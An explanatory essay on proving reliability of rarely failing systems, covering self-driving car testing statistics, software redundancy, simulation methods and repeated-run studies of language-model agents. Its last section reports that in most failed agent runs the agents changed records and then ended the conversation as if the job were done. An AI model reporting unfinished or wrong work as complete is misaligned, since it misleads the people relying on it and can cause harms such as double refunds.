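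The human benchmark is also less certain than the formula assumes, because the death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting their occupants. A test lasting decades would therefore compare the automated car with an outdated human death rate.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars when 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before a regulator allows mass operation, and 100,000 cars on public roads are already mass operation.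 A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to measure its death rate, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. By 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance needed to answer the easiest of the three questions.

### The software argument of 1993

Software engineers had met the same problem in aircraft, whose flight-control computers must almost never fail. In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about one in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy of such a system fail, and 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

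Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't avoid the wait, because engineers still have to find each remaining bug, and the last ones almost never cause a failure. Engineers had hoped that a statistical model of how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs could predict its reliability after the last fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to less than 0.1% after six. They assumed that each program's trend would continue perfectly and calculated how many more bugs engineers would have to remove to meet the requirement. The last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, depending on the program.

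Running tests faster than real time helps in some cases. If a program receives one input a day in service and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failure, and an observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t* hours. More generally, the chance of failure within the next *s* hours is *s*/(*s* + *t*). So 1,000 hours of testing without failure support about 99% reliability for a ten-hour flight, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without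 failure. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that observers know more than this about a real program, but they doubt that better statistics could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini also give data on how reliability grew while engineers debugged a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures rose only from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. At that pace, each further nine would take about 80 times as much testing. That is close to the factor of 100 for a power law with *a* = 1, so ordinary software has a heavy tail of rare bugs, like the heavy tail of rare situations. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

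They advised designing systems so that nobody has to rely on software to that degree. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so a plant also needed separate protection. The problem remains. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

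In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that they had set a fixed limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted from the number of trials to whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

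### Why a backup does not solve the problem

Redundancy seems to make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate. If a main system and its backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. A developer would have to demonstrate only four nines of reliability for each system, which is feasible, and could multiply the two failure rates to claim eight nines for the pair.

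This calculation is wrong if a single cause can make both systems fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. The cause might be a shared power supply, a dirty sensor that both rely on, or a mistake in the specification both teams worked from. If 1% of each system's failures have such a cause, both fail together about once in a million hours. The pair then has six nines instead of eight, and making the unshared failures rarer would hardly help.

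Engineers can reduce physical common causes by separating the hardware. Design mistakes are harder to keep independent, because people tend to find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by asking 27 students (nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine) to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

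Six of the versions never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made some of the same mistakes as others. The experiment covered only one problem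 and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the tenfold excess is not a general constant.

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even when the teams have no connection, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program independently gets a hard input wrong 10% of the time, and neither ever gets an easy one wrong. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on 1% of hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates. Similarly, a driving situation too rare to appear in one company's recordings will probably be missing from another company's too.

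In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used the 1986 specification, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Changing the model or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures.

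Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible trio of programs, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, a gain of about half a nine. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3, a gain of three nines. The vote mostly protected against picking an unusually bad program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419.

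Butler and Finelli show why a developer can't test two versions for independence and then multiply their failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours, so multiplying overstates the pair's reliability a thousandfold. Yet a century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. To rule out rare joint failures, the developer has to test the pair for as long as a single system with the same requirement, so redundancy can improve reliability without making it much easier to demonstrate.

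### What developers could justify beforehand

All these calculations assume that nothing is known about the system except its test record. Strigini objects that no company would put a car on the road knowing so little. Before the first public mile, its engineers have designed and analysed safeguards and run simulations. This work gives them some justified confidence, so the better question is how much the driving adds to it.

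Bayesian statistics can estimate the probability that a system's failure rate is below a given limit. The analyst starts with a "prior" distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the results. When a test has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who chooses one for mathematical convenience may make the result too optimistic without noticing.

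Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at or below our engineering goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

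Call the engineering goal *ε*, the prior confidence that the car meets it *θ*, and the rate that the developer wants to claim *p*, where *p* is larger than *ε*. For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to find. If the car meets the goal, it only just does so, with a rate of exactly *ε*. If it misses the goal, its rate is barely above *p*, because a car that only just fails the standard is the hardest kind to expose. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is then

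*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

In other words, *n* clean miles multiply the odds in the car's favour by e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*).

Suppose the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. If the developer starts out 90% confident that the car meets that goal, testing must raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.1, about 0.75, by *p* − *ε*, which is 1.08 per 100 million miles, gives 69 million miles without a death.

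| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Clean miles for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 95% | None | 153 million |
| 99% | None | None |

Someone who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and someone who starts with 90% needs a quarter of it. A short test barely changes anyone's confidence; one million failure-free miles raise it from 90% to 90.1%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in 1993. After 1,000 failure-free hours, an observer can believe that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they thought the chance was about 50% before the test.

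With the conservative method, prior confidence reduces the miles required if nobody dies during the test, but a single death greatly increases them. The assessor's 90% confidence might have rested entirely on the belief that the car was practically perfect, which a death nearly refutes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that no car can do better than about one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. With that limit and one death during the test, the worst case requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The conventional calculation, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 435 million after one death.

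The argument now depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their makers believed. Littlewood and Strigini had calculated that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other information, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify 90%, a developer would need eight earlier cars that all met the goal. Confirming with 95% confidence, by driving alone, that just one of them had met it would take 27.5 billion clean miles.

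A more promising source of prior confidence is a simple safety system separate from the main software, such as one that can only bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can analyse a small program far more thoroughly than a large neural network, and Zhao and colleagues expect much of the prior confidence to come from such a system. But it has to decide correctly when to stop, and if it depends on the same cameras and learned perception as the main system, the common-cause problem returns. The Bayesian reply therefore lets developers make strong claims if they already have strong evidence of another kind.

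### When the car and the roads keep changing

The formulas also hold only if the system and its surroundings stay the same during and after the test, which they rarely do. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate the experience gathered before it. If a regulator counted only miles driven with the current version, a company with weekly updates would have to drive 275 million miles in seven days, which would take about 65,000 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour.

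Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all earlier miles is too strict, but counting them all in full is too generous. If one update in 100 introduces a dangerous fault, nobody can be more than 99% confident in a newly updated car, however many billions of miles the previous version drove safely. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover this case. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and this confidence limits how much the old miles count.

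Changes in driving conditions have a similar effect. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars passes its test in a city where it never snows, then expands until 1% of its driving is in snow. If the cars kill one person per million miles driven in snow, those miles alone cause one death per 100 million miles of driving overall, which is about the human rate from all causes. The original test provided no evidence about this danger. Koopman warns that a company can also make the human rate too easy to beat by comparing its own low-risk driving with a human average that includes more dangerous conditions.

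Finally, the trials have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 situations ten times each, and the system always reacts to a given situation in the same way, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, not 1%.

When all the cars in a fleet run identical software, their failures can be linked, and testing can then give almost no sign of a danger. Consider a fleet that kills one person per 100 million miles on average. If the deaths happen independently, the fleet has about a 6% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Now suppose all the deaths come from a rare common cause, such as a faulty update that reaches every car at once, which occurs once in 10 billion miles on average and kills 100 people each time. The average death rate is the same, but the fleet now has a 97% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

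## Simulated and accelerated testing of rare failures

A simulator can cover more miles than any test fleet without hurting anyone, and a developer can repeat the same tests on every new version of the software. But if it simulates ordinary traffic, most trips are uneventful. Suppose a simulated car crashes on one trip in a million. Estimating the crash rate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million trips. At a minute of computing per trip, one machine would need 190 years. Testers therefore make dangerous events more common in the simulator and correct the result afterwards.

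### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. In the example, the tester alters the simulated traffic so that the car crashes on one trip in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as before. Running 10,000 trips then produces about 100 crashes. To correct for the higher crash rate, the tester counts each one as 1/10,000 of a crash. These add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives a crash rate of one in a million. The typical error is still about 10%, but the test needs only a ten-thousandth as many trips.

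In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a particular trip *x* in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. After *n* trips in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all trips that ended in a crash.

The ratio *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the trip's weight. The simulator makes every random choice with a known probability, so the tester can calculate the weight by multiplying the ratios for all the choices in the trip. If a neighbouring driver cuts in dangerously at one opportunity in 10,000 in ordinary traffic, but at one in ten in the altered traffic, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 1/1,000. Each opportunity that passes without a cut-in multiplies it by 1.11. On average, the estimate equals the true crash rate for any choice of *q*, as long as every trip that could end in a crash in ordinary traffic can also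 occur in the altered traffic.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in almost every test run. Suppose cut-ins cause half of the crashes in ordinary traffic, and the tester makes those crashes common but leaves the other half as rare as before. In 199 out of 200 test runs of 10,000 trips each, none of the other crashes occur, so the tester's estimate is half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the remaining run, one of those crashes, with a weight of about 1, raises the estimate to 100 times the true rate.

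Altering too many things at once also makes the estimate unreliable. If ten neighbouring cars each make ten choices a second for ten seconds, they make 1,000 choices in total. If each choice multiplies the weight by either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal chances, the weights vary so much that the tester needs about 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 21,000, times as many trips, which more than cancels the 10,000-fold saving. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic for this reason.

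### Reaching failure in stages

One way to find the right alterations is to approach failure gradually. One trip in ten might fall below some safety margin, one in ten of those below a tighter margin, and so on. After six such steps, the event has a probability of one in a million. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest number of simulations, and multiplying the six measured fractions gives the overall probability.

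*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) built on this idea. At each stage, its algorithm keeps the more dangerous cases and changes them slightly, favouring changes that reduce the safety margin while accounting for how likely each case is in ordinary use. It estimates the ratio between one stage and the next from the overlap between their cases, which is the "bridge", and uses a neural network to reshape both sets of cases so that they overlap more. For a given precision, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of nines, while plain simulation needs ten times as much work for each further nine.

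Sinha and colleagues allowed each method 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. In one problem, a rocket had to land in gusty wind on a pad with a 15-metre radius, and it failed about 2.3 times in 100,000 attempts. The typical error in estimating that rate was about 105% for plain simulation and about 10% for neural bridge sampling.

In another, two AI drivers in a racing game had almost the same average score, which is the measure most AI benchmarks report. They averaged 903 and 899, but one had a disastrously low score about 2.5 times in 100,000 races and the other slightly less than once. Neural bridge sampling could distinguish the two drivers at that level of rarity, though with typical errors of 48% and 35%, while plain simulation could not.

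### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. Most of the simulated cars around the one under test behave like human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the car best placed to cause a crash makes a dangerous manoeuvre. All the other cars keep their ordinary probabilities, so their choices don't change the weight, which keeps the weights from exploding as they did in the ten-car example. A forerunner, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), used hand-written rules to time the dangerous manoeuvres.

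The network learns by trial and reward, known as reinforcement learning. The reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because large weights make the estimate erratic. To get round the curse of rarity, the team deleted the moments with no risk of an imminent crash and joined up the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned the task, which it had failed to do on the full data.

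In each test of the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests (about 47 million miles) in ordinary simulated traffic. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 tests (about 23,000 miles), a 2,100-fold reduction. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, but unequal weights in the estimate made the reduction in tests roughly ten times smaller than that. These counts exclude the simulations needed to train the traffic, but the same traffic also worked for testing a second car model without retraining.

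The team then put a real car on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic to its driving software, the open-source Autoware. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary virtual traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

These savings are relative to plain simulation, not to driving on real roads. The trained traffic reproduced the crash rate of the ordinary simulated traffic, which Feng and colleagues had built from driving data and assumed to be realistic. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. Even within the simulator, the test underestimated the crash rate when they let the network learn from traffic it controlled itself instead of traffic controlled by a fixed policy.

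More recently, researchers have also tried to control which situations a test includes. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from the largest study of people's everyday driving, aiming for a set that resembles real driving and covers high-risk corner cases.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also estimate a crash rate from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. They measure how close each encounter came, for example by the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate thousand-year floods from shorter records, to model how quickly gaps become rarer as they shrink toward zero, which is a crash.

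Take all the encounters with a gap of less than one second. The theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the share of them that come closer by more than *y* seconds is approximately

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), and each further reduction of the gap by the same amount makes an encounter rarer by the same factor. The tester fits *σ* and *ξ* to the near misses and sets *y* to one second to get the share of encounters that end in a crash.

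Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters per million miles with a gap of less than one second, and that when *ξ* is zero, each quarter-second reduction in the gap makes encounters ten times rarer. The table shows how much the prediction changes with *ξ* when *σ* is held constant.

| Shape of the tail, *ξ* | Gaps under 0.75 seconds, per million miles | Gaps under 0.5 seconds, per million miles | Predicted miles per crash |
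|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 87 | 5 | 230 million |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 113 | 16 | 1.9 million |

Random variation typically changes a count of 100 by ten and a count of ten by three. A million miles of data could therefore hardly distinguish one row from the next, even though the highest predicted crash rate is about 120 times the lowest.

More data would help to determine *ξ*, but the method also assumes that a crash is a near miss with less room to spare. That is plausible for two drivers who both brake late. The assumption fails if a car's perception software fails to detect a pedestrian at all, because the car then doesn't brake, and the many close calls in which it did brake are little evidence of how often this happens. Accelerated testing can supply many simulated near misses, and Feng and colleagues found that the near misses in their accelerated tests matched those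 in ordinary simulated traffic, but using them to estimate crash rates with this method still requires the same assumption.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Developers can also test their software in simulations of real crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* for Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. Of the 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017, they kept the 72 that had usable records, a suitable vehicle and a matching Waymo map. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

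Waymo's software then replaced one human driver at a time in 91 simulations. It replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action began the crash, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in 39. Waymo's car keeps to the speed limit, so it might have avoided a crash just by arriving later than a speeding human. The team therefore timed its approach so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other driver did not try to avoid the collision. The team ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

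As initiator, the simulated car avoided all 52 crashes without braking or swerving hard. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39, or 82%, and reduced the severity of four more. In one of those four, it hit a turning car at 13 miles per hour instead of the human driver's 39, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the risk fell only from 48% to 37%. In the remaining three crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crashes.

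The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of reliability. These crashes began with people running red lights, drifting out of their lane or turning across traffic, and a car that obeys the rules and stays in its lane avoids nearly all of them. Because the sample contains only human mistakes, it cannot be used to estimate how often the software would cause a crash that no human would. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Waymo looks for such failures by other methods. The sample is also small. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of crashes that people initiate, the software could still fail in up to 5.6% of such crashes, at 95% confidence.

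The responder simulations were a harder test, but Scanlon and colleagues compared the software with the drivers in the original crashes, some of whom may have been distracted. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), a model of a sober driver watching the hazard prevented 84% of the serious injury risk for responders in reconstructed fatal crashes. That figure is not directly comparable with the 82% of crashes avoided, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from paying attention.

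### How Waymo uses simulated crashes before a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's twelve criteria for deciding whether a new version of its system is ready for the road. They range from cybersecurity to how often cars get stranded, and two rely especially on simulated crashes.

Collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that other road users start. The software has to do at least as well as the model of an attentive driver, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. It must pass separately in each group of similar scenarios, so good results with cars that run red lights cannot make up for poor results with pedestrians. The tester simulates the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result. This gives the model an advantage over a real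 driver, who would have to choose in advance.

Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo's test scenarios come from crash records, recordings of human driving, Waymo's test drives and expert analysis of what could go wrong. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its test cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and the team added scenarios such as a person breaking away from a crowd or jumping out of the back of a double-parked lorry. The team does not weight scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the test checks the car's competence but does not yield a crash rate.

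For its predicted collision risk criterion, Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. The estimate includes both actual collisions and collisions from "what if" simulations. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how engineers use these simulations to find crashes that test drivers prevented by taking over from the software. Starting from the car's recorded position and speed, they simulate what it would have done without the takeover and check whether it would have hit anyone. Where necessary, they also simulate how other road users would have reacted.

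Another criterion, for high-severity risk, is how quickly testers are still discovering new scenarios that could cause serious injuries. This is similar to Koopman's advice to watch whether surprises are still new ones.

Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria without the numerical targets. Regulators and competitors can therefore discuss what to measure, but they would need the targets to judge whether a car that passes is safe enough. Favarò and colleagues also say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single figure, so the final approval depends on the company's judgement. Waymo (2025) says the industry has not agreed on how to make this decision.

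### Whether the simulator is right about rare events

Importance sampling reduces the error from running too few simulations, but it does not correct errors in the simulator. If pedestrians step out from behind vans ten times as often in reality as in the simulated traffic, the estimate of the resulting crashes will be about ten times too low, however precise it looks. Measuring the real frequency of a one-in-a-million situation to within 10% takes about 100 million recorded encounters, which is as many as the simulations needed without importance sampling.

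Simulators partly avoid this problem by building rare situations out of more common parts. If a van blocks the view in one encounter out of 100, a pedestrian steps out in one out of 100, and a driver behind is following too closely in one out of 100, about 10,000 recorded encounters are enough to measure each rate to within 10%. If the three are independent, they coincide in one encounter in a million. But if all three are more common outside a school at closing time, they coincide more often than the simulator predicts, just as a common cause can make a system and its backup fail together. Developers can reuse data on human behaviour for every software version, which makes simulation much more practical than driving hundreds of millions of new miles after each update.

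A test also misses any danger that its designers left out. Sinha and colleagues assume that the simulator describes the world correctly, so they can find only failures that the simulator can produce. They also show that a slight error in that description can hide failures. Other researchers had proved mathematically that a small neural network could always get a toy car up a hill if the car started at rest within a given range of positions. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the network failed about 1.6 times in 100,000 attempts.

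Sensors are another source of error. The Chandler simulations modeled the average performance of Waymo's sensors, but an unusually bad reading might cause a rare crash. For collision avoidance testing, Waymo mostly uses recorded sensor data instead. Before each launch, it also repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. To pass this check, the simulator has to predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track. But the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, since nobody can safely stage a high-speed collision between two cars.

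Simulated people may also behave differently from real ones. Scanlon and colleagues made the other driver completely unresponsive, which usually makes the test harder, but they note that people might misread a driverless car's intentions and cause new kinds of crashes. Waymo's collision avoidance tests also leave out what happens after the car avoids a collision, such as another vehicle running into it because it stopped hard. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes in which drivers form an intention, notice the danger, react and then collide. The timing is closer to that of real crashes than it is with competing methods, which makes the individual crashes more believable but does not establish how often they would occur.

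The most direct check is to compare a simulator's predicted crash rate with the rate on real roads, but published comparisons are scarce. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports one for a roundabout, with 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in the simulator and 1.21 in reality. The simulator also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in five years of police reports. The result is encouraging, but it covers only human drivers at a single roundabout, and a driverless car may fail in other ways.

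A developer could make a stronger comparison by publishing a predicted crash rate before launching a driverless service and the observed rate afterwards. If minor collisions happened once per 100,000 miles, 10 million miles of driving would test their predicted rate to within about 10%, but would barely test the predicted rate of fatal crashes.

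## Repeated-run experiments on language-model agents

Language-model agents still fail often enough that researchers can study their reliability by running the same task several times. These agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's booking system. Benchmarks usually report an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show how its failures are distributed across tasks. If an agent averages 90%, its failures may be random, so that it fails any given task one time in ten, or systematic, so that it always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest.

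*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability *ρ*, its pass^k on that task is *ρ*^*k*, so random failures compound over attempts just as they do over the steps of a task. Researchers already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits programming because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked.

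| | Every task fails 10% of the time | A tenth of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| All of eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight attempts (pass@8) | 99.999999% | 90% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 97.2% | 90% |
| Up to two retries after a failure | 99.9% | 90% |

When failures are random, each retry adds a nine of reliability, provided someone notices the failure and can undo its effects. Neither retries nor voting helps when the same tasks always fail. Voting can lower accuracy on difficult tasks, since an agent that is right 40% of the time wins a majority vote of three only 35% of the time. However, a developer can find the tasks that always fail and give them to a person, which is impossible when any task might fail.

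In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally likely to fail, pass^8 would have been 2%. If the same tasks had failed every time and the rest had always succeeded, it would have been 61%. The measured result falls between the two because GPT-4o failed more often on some tasks than on others, but also failed some tasks only some of the time.

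When an agent has been run only a few times, raising its observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, this method estimates pass^8 at 43%. Yao and colleagues' formula instead uses the share of all possible choices of eight runs that contain only successes. Nine of the 45 choices do, so the formula estimates pass^8 at 20%.

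### Current models

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 18 models. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support, and ran each task 20 times with each model. The table shows five of the models. Its last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of each model's failed runs that came from tasks it never solved.

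| Model | Average success | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved 1–19 times | Tasks solved all 20 times | Failed runs on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra has a slightly lower average than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved nearly three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. Most of Astra's failures are systematic, unlike most of Sol's. A company that tests its tasks in advance and keeps the difficult ones for its staff would benefit more from Astra. A company that can check every result cheaply and try again would prefer Sol, which solved 87% of the tasks at least once, against 71% for Astra. Twenty runs classify tasks only roughly, because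 a model with a true success rate of 86% on a task has about a 5% chance of solving it 20 times in a row.

Checking an agent's results is difficult. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had tried to change a record and then ended the conversation normally, as if the job were done. Retrying such a task without checking what the agent changed could refund a customer twice. Only the benchmark's comparison with the correct database exposed the mistake, and a real company has no correct database to compare against.

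In most failed runs, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. For example, an employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to edit. The agent requested new access, the tool refused because the employee already had access, and the agent never resolved the error. Some of the variation between runs also comes from the simulated customers. An automated check flagged about 6% of their follow-up messages as inconsistent with the task, although human reviewers often disagreed with those flags.

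Training can remove random failures but leave systematic ones. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by rewarding it for completed tasks, which raised its average success rate from 52% to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) analysed the results in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and found almost no change in the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 20 attempts. The model had mainly become more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. Its success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

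### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) looked at more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
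| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

The paper's first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation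 came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers.

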